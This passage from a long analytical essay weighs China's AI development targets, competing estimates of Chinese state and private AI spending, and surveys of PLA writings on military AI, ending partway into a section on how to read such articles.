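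China clearly has a large AI industry that grew faster than the State Council required, and none of this shows that anyone falsified the figures. The claim that the industry reached its 2030 target in 2025 is weaker, because it depends on how a ministry institute defined the industry. None of the official releases gives a total for the related industries, which the State Council wanted to exceed 5 trillion yuan by 2025.

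### The goals without numbers

The State Council also wanted "some technologies and applications" to reach a world-leading level by 2025. By its own account it had already met this goal in 2017, when it claimed that Chinese voice and visual recognition led the world. Its 2025 goal of major breakthroughs in basic theory was more demanding, and its 2030 goals added world-leading theory, technology and applications "on the whole".

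By 2025 Chinese companies were making some of the best language models in the world, though not the very best. Recorded Future estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and that the gap was shrinking. It found that China trailed the United States, or did not clearly lead, in every area it compared, including funding, talent and computing power. According to Chen Changhua's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), Chinese developers made seven of the 28 highest-ranked models in March 2026, more than any country except the United States. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

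The evidence on original research is more mixed. Tsinghua University had 643 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2021 and 2024. CAICT's annual report describes GRPO, a method proposed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the one developers use most for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in large models. That is a real contribution to core algorithms, one of the weaknesses the State Council admitted in 2017. But CAICT also concedes that several Chinese models with around a trillion parameters produced no leap in ability comparable to OpenAI o1's. This is fairly good evidence, because a state institute had little reason to volunteer the comparison.

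How much credit Chinese developers deserve depends partly on their use of distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Recorded Future advised Western companies to guard against it. Distillation matters little to whether Chinese products are good, since a distilled model can be as useful as any other. It matters more to the goal of leading in AI theory, because a developer can use it to close in on a rival but will find it hard to get ahead by copying the rival's answers.

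Chips remain the clearest case of a lasting weakness. Recorded Future found that Chinese manufacturers still had trouble producing the most advanced chips and were unlikely to meet the fast-growing demand for AI processors. There are signs of progress. DefenseMirror's *China's Core Artificial Intelligence Industry to Touch $170B In 2025* (2025) cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese-made chips made up more than half of those in Chinese data centres in late 2024. The estimate is second-hand, and the Chinese share could also rise because American export controls keep foreign chips out.

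An achievement can easily sound bigger than it is. CAICT ran DeepSeek's R1 model on Chinese chips and found that some of them roughly matched the accuracy DeepSeek had reported with Nvidia's H800. But accuracy depends mainly on the model, so the same model should give similar answers on any chip that works properly. It is harder to make a chip that runs the model quickly and cheaply, and to train the next model on thousands of those chips.

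### Whether the plan caused the growth

China could have met a target without the plan contributing much. The State Council wrote its plan five years before ChatGPT, and much of the recent growth comes from the worldwide AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release. Sun cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that global investment in AI will grow by about 32 percent a year from 2024 to 2029. China's growth of 24 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025 is not obviously different. Triolo and Goodrich pointed out in 2018 that Chinese companies had already invested heavily before the State Council acted.

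Still, some effects can be traced. The plan called for new university departments, and in 2018 the education ministry approved an undergraduate major in AI. Ding reports in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that universities across the country quickly adopted the major, though many lacked the computing power and data to give students practical experience. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Recorded Future describes as almost certainly state-affiliated, opened in 2020 and now leads a national working group on standards for large models. Recorded Future judged that state support had "very likely" helped Chinese researchers, but that regulation had probably slowed companies with products for the public.

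The best guess is that the plan helped with training and research, and that companies and the world market account for most of the rest of China's growth in AI. A stronger claim would require a good estimate of what that growth would have been without the plan, and nobody has one.

### From civilian AI to the armed forces

A large civilian AI industry gives the PLA more engineers to recruit and more products to adapt. An open-weight model can save a military laboratory the cost of training its own. But the industry's revenue is a poor measure of these benefits, because most of it comes from applications such as phones, computers and connected cars, which count toward the core industry whether or not any headquarters uses AI to plan operations.

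Civilian tests also leave out most of what an army would need. A model may do well on public benchmarks and still fail when a radio link is damaged or an enemy feeds it false data.

Recorded Future compares American perceptions of Chinese AI with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders overestimated the number of Soviet missiles until satellite photographs gave them better data in 1961. A government can misjudge a rival it can't observe directly, but the comparison doesn't show that current fears are exaggerated. Better data is also harder to get for AI, because satellite photographs can't show how well a staff officer works with a language model.

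### Where the sceptics went wrong

Schmidt's summary of the plan was wrong about 2025, since China was not "better than us" in AI that year. People who dismissed the plan were also wrong. It was "aspirational", as DigiChina's translators said, but that didn't mean China would achieve little of what it aspired to.

In 2020 the Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne compared China with Japan, which many people in the 1980s had expected to overtake the United States in computing. As Ding quotes them, they thought China looked "less likely to overtake the United States" in AI than Japan had in computers. They expected the challenge to fade because they believed China could not produce fundamental innovations. The United States remains ahead, so their main forecast still holds. But the challenge grew instead of fading, and by 2025 the gap between the two countries' models was a matter of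 months.

Ding co-wrote a 2023 essay, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. In his later essay, he reported that some Chinese models were beating their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks. His doubts were now about adoption, and he argued that China was better at producing new AI than at spreading it through the economy. He noted that China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to information technology, and that American firms used cloud computing at more than twice the rate of Chinese ones.

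This is a better argument, because it concerns a problem that can arise even if Chinese laboratories do well. But the cloud comparison dates from 2018, and another of Ding's figures, on small firms' use of the cloud, dates from 2013. Neither can show how quickly Chinese firms have adopted AI since. The age of the evidence needs checking for the sceptics' claims as well as the government's.

### Seventy and ninety percent

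The State Council's AI+ policy of August 2025 is about adoption, where Ding sees China's weakness. Sorted the same way as the 2017 plan, it is mostly tasks. It mentions a few strengths, such as abundant data and a complete industrial system, but has no equivalent of the earlier list of weaknesses. Readers have to infer the weaknesses from the tasks, which include breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters. Trivium China makes a similar inference in *The AI Plus initiative*, reading a passage on managing the risks of state investment as a sign that Beijing worries about money going to weak companies.

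The two numerical targets are easy to misquote. In CSET's English translation of the policy, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70 percent by 2027, and their "adoption rate" is to exceed 90 percent by 2030. Both terms translate the same Chinese word, 普及率.

The State Council never said what the 70 and 90 percent are percentages of. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, presented the target as a share of the economy, and ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* presented it as a share of the country. The percentages could instead refer to people who own an AI phone, companies that use an agent, or new devices on sale. China could reach 90 percent of new phones within a few years just because people replace their old ones. Reaching 90 percent of companies would be far harder,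 and 90 percent of economic output harder still.

Singer's headline went on to say that the policy "won't work". He argued that putting AI into a hospital takes months or years of development, whereas the food-delivery apps of the 2010s used technology that already worked. That development needs funding, but venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, its lowest level in a decade. Trivium adds that Beijing wants state-owned enterprises to lead the way, yet in a 2022 survey only 4.5 percent of their executives said that their digital transformation was meeting expectations.

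It is too early to say whether Singer was right. The core industry grew by 40 percent in the year he was writing about, despite the shortage of venture capital. But half of that growth came from infrastructure, so he could still be right about hospitals. He also warned Washington against underestimating China, as he thought it had done with 5G and industrial robots.

The first official results don't measure the targets. Chen Lin reports that over 30 percent of larger manufacturers were using AI by October 2026, but this leaves out small firms and everything outside manufacturing. Chen also reports that companies shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of the year. Converting that to a percentage would require knowing how many devices people already have.

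ChinaTalk points out that the targets have no objective metrics, and calls them "more symbolic than rigorous". It expects them to matter anyway, because officials in ministries, provinces and cities will want programmes that show their commitment, much as mayors did after 2017. A target can therefore change what officials do without showing foreign readers how far China has got. ChinaTalk also found no mention of defence or the military in the policy, so even full success would not be evidence of a PLA achievement.

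The industry ministry has since begun to define some of the terms. According to Chen Lin, it has published standards for grading the intelligence of seven types of device, including phones, computers, televisions and glasses. More than 100 products have already reached the "assisted" level, meaning they can understand what a user wants and offer help unprompted. If the ministry counts every device at that level, China could pass 70 percent by 2027 mainly through ordinary sales of new phones. If it requires a higher grade, or counts companies rather than devices, China could be well below 70 percent.

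## From announced sums to money spent

China's AI targets don't show what the government spends. The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019) notes that Beijing has never given a clear figure for its total investment in AI. Foreign officials and journalists have used their own numbers instead, and one of the most widely repeated came from an American general.

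### The $70 billion figure

At a breakfast in Washington on 26 July 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, estimated total spending on AI systems in China at $12 billion in 2017. She expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020, which implies growth of about 80 percent a year. She published no method, and MIT Technology Review later called the figure's origin "something of a mystery".

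Jamieson told her audience to "go compare what we're spending to what China is spending", and reporters did. Pawlyk (2018), in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the Pentagon was spending "hundreds of millions". Her next paragraph cited the research firm Govini, whose numbers imply about $2.4 billion for AI in the 2017 fiscal year. The Next Web (2018) put American spending at "a couple billion". A year later, two commentators in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI research and development (R&D) in fiscal 2020.

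These comparisons are between different kinds of spending. Total spending on AI systems would include purchases by companies, cities and the central government, and would cover finished products as well as research. The $4 billion was one department's research budget, so it left out every other American agency and every American company. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a paper for CSET, Acharya and Arnold (2019) point out that Jamieson had mentioned neither R&D nor public spending. The commentators added those details themselves, though her invitation to compare what "we're spending" encouraged them.

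American companies' investment in AI would have been a fairer comparison, and an estimate was available at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) estimated that American technology companies had invested $20 billion to $30 billion in AI in 2016, while the Pentagon's unclassified investment was just over $600 million. Jamieson's $12 billion for the whole of China would put China well behind those companies. Company investment isn't quite the same as spending on AI systems, but it is much closer to it than the Pentagon's research budget is.

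### An industry target reported as spending

Jamieson also cited the 2017 plan's target of a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, by 2030. The target was for the industry's size, not government spending, but Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted her as saying that China wanted an industry "boasting" that sum "in cash". She concluded that the plan was "a true moonshot", a label Rogier Creemers had rejected a year earlier.

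Some press coverage had already treated the target for the size of China's AI industry as spending. Pachal (2017), in *China thinks it can build better AI than Google*, wrote that China was "willing to bet $150 billion", under a headline about "spending tons of money". His next paragraph correctly described the $150 billion as the size of a domestic industry. DatacenterDynamics' *China announces major AI plans, hopes to become world leader by 2030* described the figure correctly from the start. The difference matters because a government can reach an industry target while spending little, if customers buy enough, or miss it after spending a great deal.

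### Counting the research money for 2018

Acharya and Arnold tried to work out how much the Chinese government had spent on AI research. China's finance ministry does not report AI spending separately, so they took its spending totals for 2018 and estimated AI's share of each.

According to the ministry, central and local governments spent 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) on science and technology that year. It listed 64.9 billion yuan of this as basic research and 371.8 billion as applied research and experimental development, and gave no description of most of the rest.

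To estimate AI's share of basic research money, Acharya and Arnold used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China as a sample. A keyword search found 1,268 AI-related grants, worth 3.1 percent of the total. In the foundation's own figures for its main programme, the share was 1.2 percent for "AI", or 3.2 percent with "automation" included. They therefore assumed that AI received between 1 and 3 percent of all basic research money.

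For applied research, they reviewed 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programs, which invite bids for practical projects. The calls covered 594 sub-projects. Of these, 22 met a strict test, which required a description to mention AI, intelligent systems or a known AI method, and 85 met a looser one that accepted anything "smart" or robotic. They assumed that sub-projects within a programme received equal sums, which put AI's share of the money at 3 to 13 percent. They then lowered the upper figure to 10 percent because many of the extra projects probably spent heavily on hardware.

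Estimating defence spending on AI required more guesswork. The ministry did not explain 308.8 billion yuan of the science and technology total. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, though they thought this highly unlikely. They counted 60 percent of it as R&D, based on a study of 2011 spending, and assumed that between 1 and 10 percent of that R&D money went to AI.

| Type of research | Starting sum (yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI R&D in 2018 | Their certainty |
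|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 billion | 1–3% | $90–290 million | Low to moderate |
| Applied and experimental | 371.8 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Defence | about 185 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| Total | | | $2.0–8.4 billion | Very low |

They offered these numbers only as a rough order of magnitude. They had low to moderate confidence that China's public spending on AI R&D was a few billion dollars, and moderate to high confidence that it was not much higher.

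The ceiling is more certain because it depends less on AI's exact share of R&D. The ministry itemised about $63 billion of R&D in total in 2018, so Jamieson's $70 billion would have exceeded all of it if he meant government research. Even with civilian spending at the top of its range, total AI spending could reach $20 billion only if more than half of all presumed military R&D went to AI.

The weakest assumption is the AI share of defence research. Acharya and Arnold had no data on it and no evidence that it was higher or lower than the civilian share, so they used roughly the civilian figure. The bottom of their defence range isn't a true minimum, because it still treats all the unexplained money as military. The assumption about applied research has better support but affects the total more, because applied research makes up between two thirds and four fifths of it. The calls they reviewed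 proposed 13.6 billion yuan of spending, less than 4 percent of the sum they applied the result to.

MIT Technology Review used the estimate to argue that the United States might be outspending China on military AI. It later corrected its article to be more cautious about China's military spending, which was sensible because there was little evidence on that spending. Acharya and Arnold made a broader comparison, finding Chinese public spending to be of the same order of magnitude as American plans for fiscal 2020, which included nearly $1 billion for civilian agencies and $4 billion for the Pentagon.

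Two months later, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) published a far smaller figure for a narrower category in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*. They looked for civilian spending by China's central government that they could fairly compare with American federal spending. Using the US government's definition of AI research, they found $138 million for 2018. A keyword search of the key R&D programmes turned up 61 projects, but only 11 met the definition. Many of the others used words like "artificial intelligence" but had little to do with it.

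Colvin and colleagues found that AI made up 0.7 percent of the key programmes' money. Applying that share to all applied research would reduce Acharya and Arnold's lower figure of $1.6 billion to under $400 million, but Colvin and colleagues did not think such a national total would be credible. The foundation and the key programmes accounted for only about a tenth of the government's civilian R&D, and both teams had chosen programmes already known to fund AI. Colvin and colleagues' figure of $138 million is also a lower bound, because it excludes AI work within projects mainly about robotics or other related fields.

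Even an accurate count of grants can mislead. Colvin and colleagues found that the Chinese foundation's grants can't pay a lead researcher's salary, whereas American ones can cover up to two months of it. A Chinese grant may therefore leave more money for the rest of the project than an American grant of the same size.

### From $628 billion to $8 billion

The largest announced sums come from guidance funds, state-backed investment funds that pledge some public capital and seek much more from others. In 2018, the city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for AI, which Western commentators compared with American federal research spending. Colvin and colleagues objected that the $15 billion didn't appear to be an annual sum, a research budget, central government money or money actually spent.

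Luong (2024) explained in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the government usually sets a fund's target and supplies 20 to 30 percent of it. The other investors are often state-owned companies and banks. Some targets are very optimistic. One fund in Hubei had a target of 1 trillion yuan, equal to about a third of the province's annual economic output. Shanghai's AI fund began operating in August 2019 with a tenth of its $15 billion target.

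Acharya and Arnold identified 48 guidance funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technologies and estimated how much of their announced money could have reached AI businesses in 2018.

| Step | Assumption | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Announced targets | | $628 billion |
| Money raised by late 2018 | At most a third | $209 billion |
| Money invested in 2018 | A fifth | about $40 billion |
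| Money invested in AI | 5–20% | $2–8 billion |

The result is between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of the original sum. The first two assumptions are generous. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, and several of these 48 had only just started. The rate of a fifth a year comes from the "Big Fund", a national fund for the chip industry that invested unusually fast. Most guidance funds spread their investments over up to ten years.

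The AI share is harder to judge. Acharya and Arnold assumed it was about twice the share they had found in the research programmes, because most of the 48 funds covered many technologies. But a fund set up for AI, like Shanghai's, would presumably put far more than 20 percent of its money into it. The $2 billion to $8 billion also isn't research spending, since a company can use an investment for salaries, marketing or offices.

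The final figure isn't all government money. The government's share is 20 to 30 percent of the fund's target, so applying that percentage to the final figure can understate the public part. If the government paid its full share and the fund raised only a third of its target, public money would make up most of what the fund had.

Other evidence is mixed. Colvin and colleagues put all venture capital investment in Chinese AI companies at about $6 billion in 2018, so guidance funds should have supplied less than that. But Recorded Future cites National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) research that found guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread over 2013 to 2023, when most of the deals took place, that averages $16.7 billion a year, twice Acharya and Arnold's upper figure. NBER's researchers defined AI firms very broadly and counted 9,623 of them, while a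 narrower database covers investments in 2,100. The broad definition may explain much of the gap, but Acharya and Arnold may also have guessed too low.

Some announced money does get spent. The Big Fund had invested about 60 percent of its first round by the end of 2017, three and a half years after it began. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that the fund received another 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Announced sums for provincial funds deserve more doubt, especially in the places Luong describes, where officials set up AI funds even though there were few local AI companies.

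In March 2025, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), announced a guidance fund that would seek to raise 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) and run for twenty years. Even if the fund raises the full amount, it would have an average of about $7 billion a year to divide among AI, quantum science, energy and other fields.

### Estimates since 2023

The low figure for 2018 predates ChatGPT and the investment boom that followed, so it isn't evidence of what China spends today. Later estimates range from a few billion dollars to well over $100 billion a year, mainly because they include different things.

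Recorded Future's May 2025 assessment covers research budgets and guidance funds. VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions* reports a Bank of America forecast for the whole country. For companies, China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites a forecast by researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University, and Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* summarises a September 2026 survey by the consultancy Rhodium Group.

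| Source of estimate | Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | 2025 | Several billion dollars a year | Central government AI R&D |
| Recorded Future, using NBER data | 2013–2023 | $16.7 billion a year | Guidance-fund investment in AI firms |
| Bank of America | 2025 | $84–98 billion | Public and private spending on AI, including $56 billion of public investment |
| Zhang Yu's team | 2025 | 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) | AI investment by leading technology companies and state telecoms operators |
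| Rhodium Group | 2026 | $139 billion | AI infrastructure investment by 13 companies |

The first row is the closest successor to Acharya and Arnold's civilian estimate, and Recorded Future has low confidence in it. Recorded Future judged that American federal spending on civilian AI research was probably somewhat higher than China's. It thought China was probably ahead once guidance funds and local governments were included, but American private investment was far larger than China's.

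Bank of America's estimate of $56 billion in public investment can't plausibly be all research money, because that would be about a third of Beijing's entire 2025 science and technology budget of 1.24 trillion yuan. The figure presumably includes data centres and investment by state companies. Adding the rows together therefore risks double counting, because China Mobile's spending could count as public investment in one estimate and corporate investment in another.

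The two company estimates agree fairly well. Rhodium expects investment to grow by 103 percent in 2026, which implies about 460 billion yuan for 2025, close to the 490 billion that Zhang's team forecast. Rhodium also estimates that China's AI infrastructure expansion is 15 to 20 percent the size of America's. Much of the growth in 2026 comes from ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok. RAND found that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement for Chinese industry had levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as the state relied more on mandates and investments. Rising AI investment in China is therefore poor evidence that the government's own AI budget is rising.

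American politicians still compare one country's total investment with the other's government budget. In May 2024, Senator Chuck Schumer presented a $32 billion AI proposal and warned of China investing $50 billion while "we're going to invest in nothing". Ritchie Frierson (2024) called this reasoning misleading in *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority* because it overlooks private money. Between 2013 and 2022, American AI start-ups raised $213 billion in venture capital and Chinese ones raised $82 billion.

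The best-known estimate of the PLA's spending on AI is from 2021, when researchers at CSET used public contracts to put it at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US artificial intelligence*, they compared this with $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for the Pentagon, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Which side spent more depends partly on whether those systems count as AI. As quoted in *China matching Pentagon spending*, the researchers thought the PLA probably spent more than the contracts showed, because more of the money goes through R&D.

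In July 2023 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told lawmakers that the PLA spent 1 to 2 percent of its budget on AI and the Pentagon only 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Defense One's *US is losing AI edge to China, experts tell lawmakers* quotes him but gives no method. His percentages look like CSET's dollar figures converted to shares of each defence budget. In 2020 China's announced defence budget was about $180 billion and the Pentagon's a little over $700 billion, so CSET's ranges are roughly 0.9 to 1.5 percent and 0.1 to 0.2 percent. If Wang got his percentages from CSET, his testimony isn't independent evidence. Percentages also make the gap look about tenfold, when in dollars it was about twofold.

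### Announcing 2 trillion yuan twice

In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that China was "preparing to spend" about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. Government agencies were still drafting the plan. On the same day, Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026) described China as "committing $295 billion".

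Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the $295 billion figure to January 2025, when officials launching guidelines on data infrastructure projected total investment of about 2 trillion yuan over five years. The plan Bloomberg reported may not be the same one, since it added a requirement for at least 80 percent domestic chips. The 2025 figure was a forecast of investment from all sources, not a government budget. It comes to about $60 billion a year, while Trivium expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $760 billion in 2026 alone.

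OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030* reports that the industry ministry has since called for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure. The NDRC has cited projections of about 4 trillion yuan for the country's computing network between 2026 and 2030. These plans overlap in time and purpose, so adding them up would probably count some data centres more than once.

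Some of the money already spent has bought little useful computing power. In November 2026 *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, criticised local governments that had bought land and chips without working out who would use them. Some of the resulting centres have chips too weak for large language models. *Study Times* reported that 71.4 percent of server racks nationwide were in use at the end of June, but this figure doesn't measure how much work their processors were doing.

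## What studies of PLA writings have found

Since 2017, several teams outside China have read large numbers of texts by Chinese officers, engineers and military academics to learn what the PLA wants AI to do, which spending figures don't show. Their conclusions differ considerably, partly because the writing has changed but more because each team read a different part of it.

### The battlefield singularity

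*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) was the first large survey. It used Chinese press reports, government plans, academic articles, technical papers and patents, and Kania described it as an initial report that was not comprehensive. She gave no rule for choosing her sources, so readers cannot tell from it how common any view was.

The title comes from an idea she attributed to "certain PLA thinkers". AI forecasters usually use "singularity" to mean the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, but these writers used the word (奇点) for a point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind to follow. Commanders would then have to move from being "in the loop", taking part in each decision, to being "on the loop", keeping final authority but letting machines make most of the decisions.

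Kania qualified her findings carefully, though often in footnotes. She found no formal PLA strategy for AI and no agreed theory of AI in war. She warned that she used "the PLA" as shorthand for people who probably disagreed, with technical officers on one side and operational commanders on the other. She also thought it infeasible to judge from open sources how advanced the reported systems were. She considered full autonomy unlikely in the near term because PLA commanders prefer to centralise control.

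Later surveys suggest that the singularity was a minority idea. In the 52 newspaper articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan read, most authors wanted people to command autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, with looser control in tactical fighting. Many seemed to draw on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Only a few expected the speed and complexity of combat to lead to machines replacing people completely.

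Later work gives less support to another of Kania's suggestions, that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take people out of the loop. She noted that PLA writers had so far said little about law and ethics, but within a few years Pollpeter and Kerrigan found such writing. The PLA writers they studied worried that machines would kill civilians, that soldiers fighting through screens would grow numb to killing, and that nobody would know whom to hold responsible.

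### Counting arguments instead of quoting generals

CSET took a more systematic approach in *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*. It argued that high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI development goes in practice, and that critics can dismiss leaders' public statements as "cheap talk", which is easy to produce whether or not it is true. It therefore examined writing by people closer to the work, using 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities.

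CSET's framework separated two sets of arguments. One concerned how AI would change military capabilities, such as the ability to find and strike targets or to deploy a force more cheaply. The other concerned strategic stability, meaning whether rival powers can avoid a war that neither wants. Because CSET assessed every article in the same way, it could report which arguments came up most often, which a collection of striking quotations can't show.

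The authors were optimistic about the capabilities of smart munitions, drones and reconnaissance software, but pessimistic about AI's effect on stability. They argued most often that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation and make it harder to retaliate after an attack. They particularly feared American systems, including the AGM-158C, a long-range anti-ship missile.

They also tended to credit the United States with more military AI than public reporting supported, at times relying on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment. CSET compared this with the Cold War "missile gap". Recorded Future later made the same comparison about American fears of China, so each side may have been frightened partly by the other's plans. Counting arguments can't correct for this, because an exaggerated American forecast repeated by ten authors is counted ten times.

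Bassler and Noon quoted several theorists in their 2021 essay but gave no count. They wrote that these theorists were "not authoritative" but offered a "crucial glimpse" of PLA thinking. One expected Star Wars to "become a reality". Others described crewed "mothership" fighters directing drones, and swarms that overwhelm an enemy by numbers.

Bassler and Noon admitted that China might be "merely stumbling along" behind American ideas, but they hoped that a better understanding of intelligentization would spur American military efforts "regardless of China's actual progress". An army can sensibly prepare for what a rival hopes to do before the rival can do it. But because the essay makes its case regardless of China's progress, it isn't evidence of that progress.

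One of their firmer claims was that intelligentization "clearly seeks" highly centralised decision-making, which an enemy could then attack. More recent work makes that less clear. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future US-China Conflict* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) found a "fundamental tension" in PLA writings over how much to leave to commanders on the spot. *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* (Tang) reports that in June 2026 *PLA Daily* called for units to choose their own tactics within limits set from above, while the Party was tightening political control over the officer corps.

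### Bresnick's 59 articles on obstacles

Sam Bresnick of CSET spent about six months reading Chinese journals for expressions of doubt about AI, to check whether China cared less than the United States about its risks. He told Lawfare that he kept hearing this claim and was never satisfied with the reasons people gave for it.

Bresnick searched an academic database for articles published between 2020 and 2022 whose titles or abstracts mentioned AI or machine learning along with terms such as "weapon" or "deterrence". He read 130 relevant articles in full and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to building or fielding military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at non-PLA universities 12. The other 11 listed either no affiliation or one outside these groups.

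The authors Bresnick studied believed that AI gave China a chance to catch up with the American military or overtake it. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then a senior science official on the Central Military Commission, had expressed the same hope in 2017 with 弯道超车, a driving term for overtaking on a bend. (Bresnick translated it as to "overtake [competitors] on the curve" and Kania as to "change paradigms", which suggests a more radical change.) But most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military intelligentization was "still in its infancy" compared with other military powers. Bresnick suspected that they were overstating how far behind China was.

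The PLA writers' most concrete complaints were about data. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it, so other units couldn't use it to train their systems. China had not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them might behave differently in battle. Even data from real fighting would be hard to label correctly, because the enemy would try to deceive whoever collected it.

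The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were much lower in quality than the best foreign ones. Other authors described trouble telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters. They also pointed out that drones produce more video than military links can carry, and that jamming can cut a drone off from its ground station. A swarm needs a more complex network than a single remote-controlled aircraft because its members have to keep sharing data. Long-range links are difficult or impossible underwater.

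They also worried about testing, because nobody can try out an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the tests are expensive. China lacked common standards for testing, and one complaint was that combat systems were developing in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Many authors didn't trust AI itself. They wrote that people couldn't see why it recommended a course of action, that an enemy could fool it with specially designed inputs, and that its mistakes could start or widen a war or kill civilians and friendly troops.

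Bresnick judged that the American military faced many of the same problems. He thought the difficulties with data, high-end sensors, standards and testing might be especially relevant to China.

One of Bresnick's rules probably makes his list of weaknesses too long. Because open criticism of the PLA can harm a career, he treated a recommendation to work on a technology as evidence of a shortcoming even when the author didn't admit that China was behind in it. This is reasonable up to a point, but engineers everywhere recommend more research, often on things their own side already does well.

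Bresnick also acknowledged that the writers he studied might not know of the latest secret work, and that those who did would be unlikely to discuss it in a journal. He did not claim that any of them had influence inside the PLA.

### Have the writings changed since 2023?

Colonel Koichiro Takagi of Japan's army read every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 in all. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he reported that 132 of them, a little over a third, referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. He chose 2023 because Xi had raised intelligentization at the Party congress in October 2022. Takagi mistakenly thought Xi had not mentioned it at the 2017 congress, but this doesn't affect the count.

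Decision-making was the most common use in Takagi's tally, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons with 27, operations against human cognition with 14 and battlefield awareness with 10. The writers were well aware of the dangers and discussed weapons that escape control, biased training data, unintended first strikes and crises that move faster than politicians can. Takagi concluded that they were betting on AI anyway because they expected it to create new forms of war, in which today's problems might no longer matter.

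RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large survey. It reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and official media, dated January 2024 to July 2025. It found that the writers were preoccupied with the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Researchers were working on spotting small drones, recognising radar jamming, tracking ships and dividing targets among a swarm. Two officers of an air defence brigade proposed a system that would publish a live list of targets and assign each to the most suitable weapon, as an app dispatches orders to drivers.

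Logistics was the other main theme. Local army, navy and air force units all reported using AI to manage warehouses. This is a change from 2017, when Kania noted that logistics had received less attention than other uses.

Wang and colleagues found "only conceptual discussions" of the more dramatic promises, such as using AI to speed up decisions in battle or make machines fight together, with no concrete applications or published results. They also cited a state television report from January 2026, after their review period, in which researchers at a PLA university tested swarm software on real aircraft and one operator controlled more than 200 drones. That work is well beyond a concept, but it was a test by researchers and doesn't show that any unit has been equipped with the system.

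Authors still complained of too little real-world data and unreliable communications, and they now also worried about officers who don't understand AI and chatbots that make things up. The main change since Bresnick's sample is that the writing has become more specific. It still expresses both hope and worry.

There are a few signs of greater confidence. Kania reported in 2017 that the PLA feared a "generational gap" between its forces and America's. In August 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote of creating a new generational gap with developed countries' armed forces, this time in China's favour. But her article celebrated the leadership's contributions to building a world-class military, and writers don't dwell on weaknesses in such pieces.

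Foreign analysts may have changed their tone more than Chinese authors have. In March 2026, *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul 2026) described China's "rapid push" to bring AI into its forces. The three had previously been reading a different kind of evidence, the PLA's published requests for proposals, in which units ask suppliers for equipment.

### Forecasts, borrowings, bids and complaints

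PLA articles on AI mix several kinds of statement, often in one paragraph, and they aren't equally good evidence.

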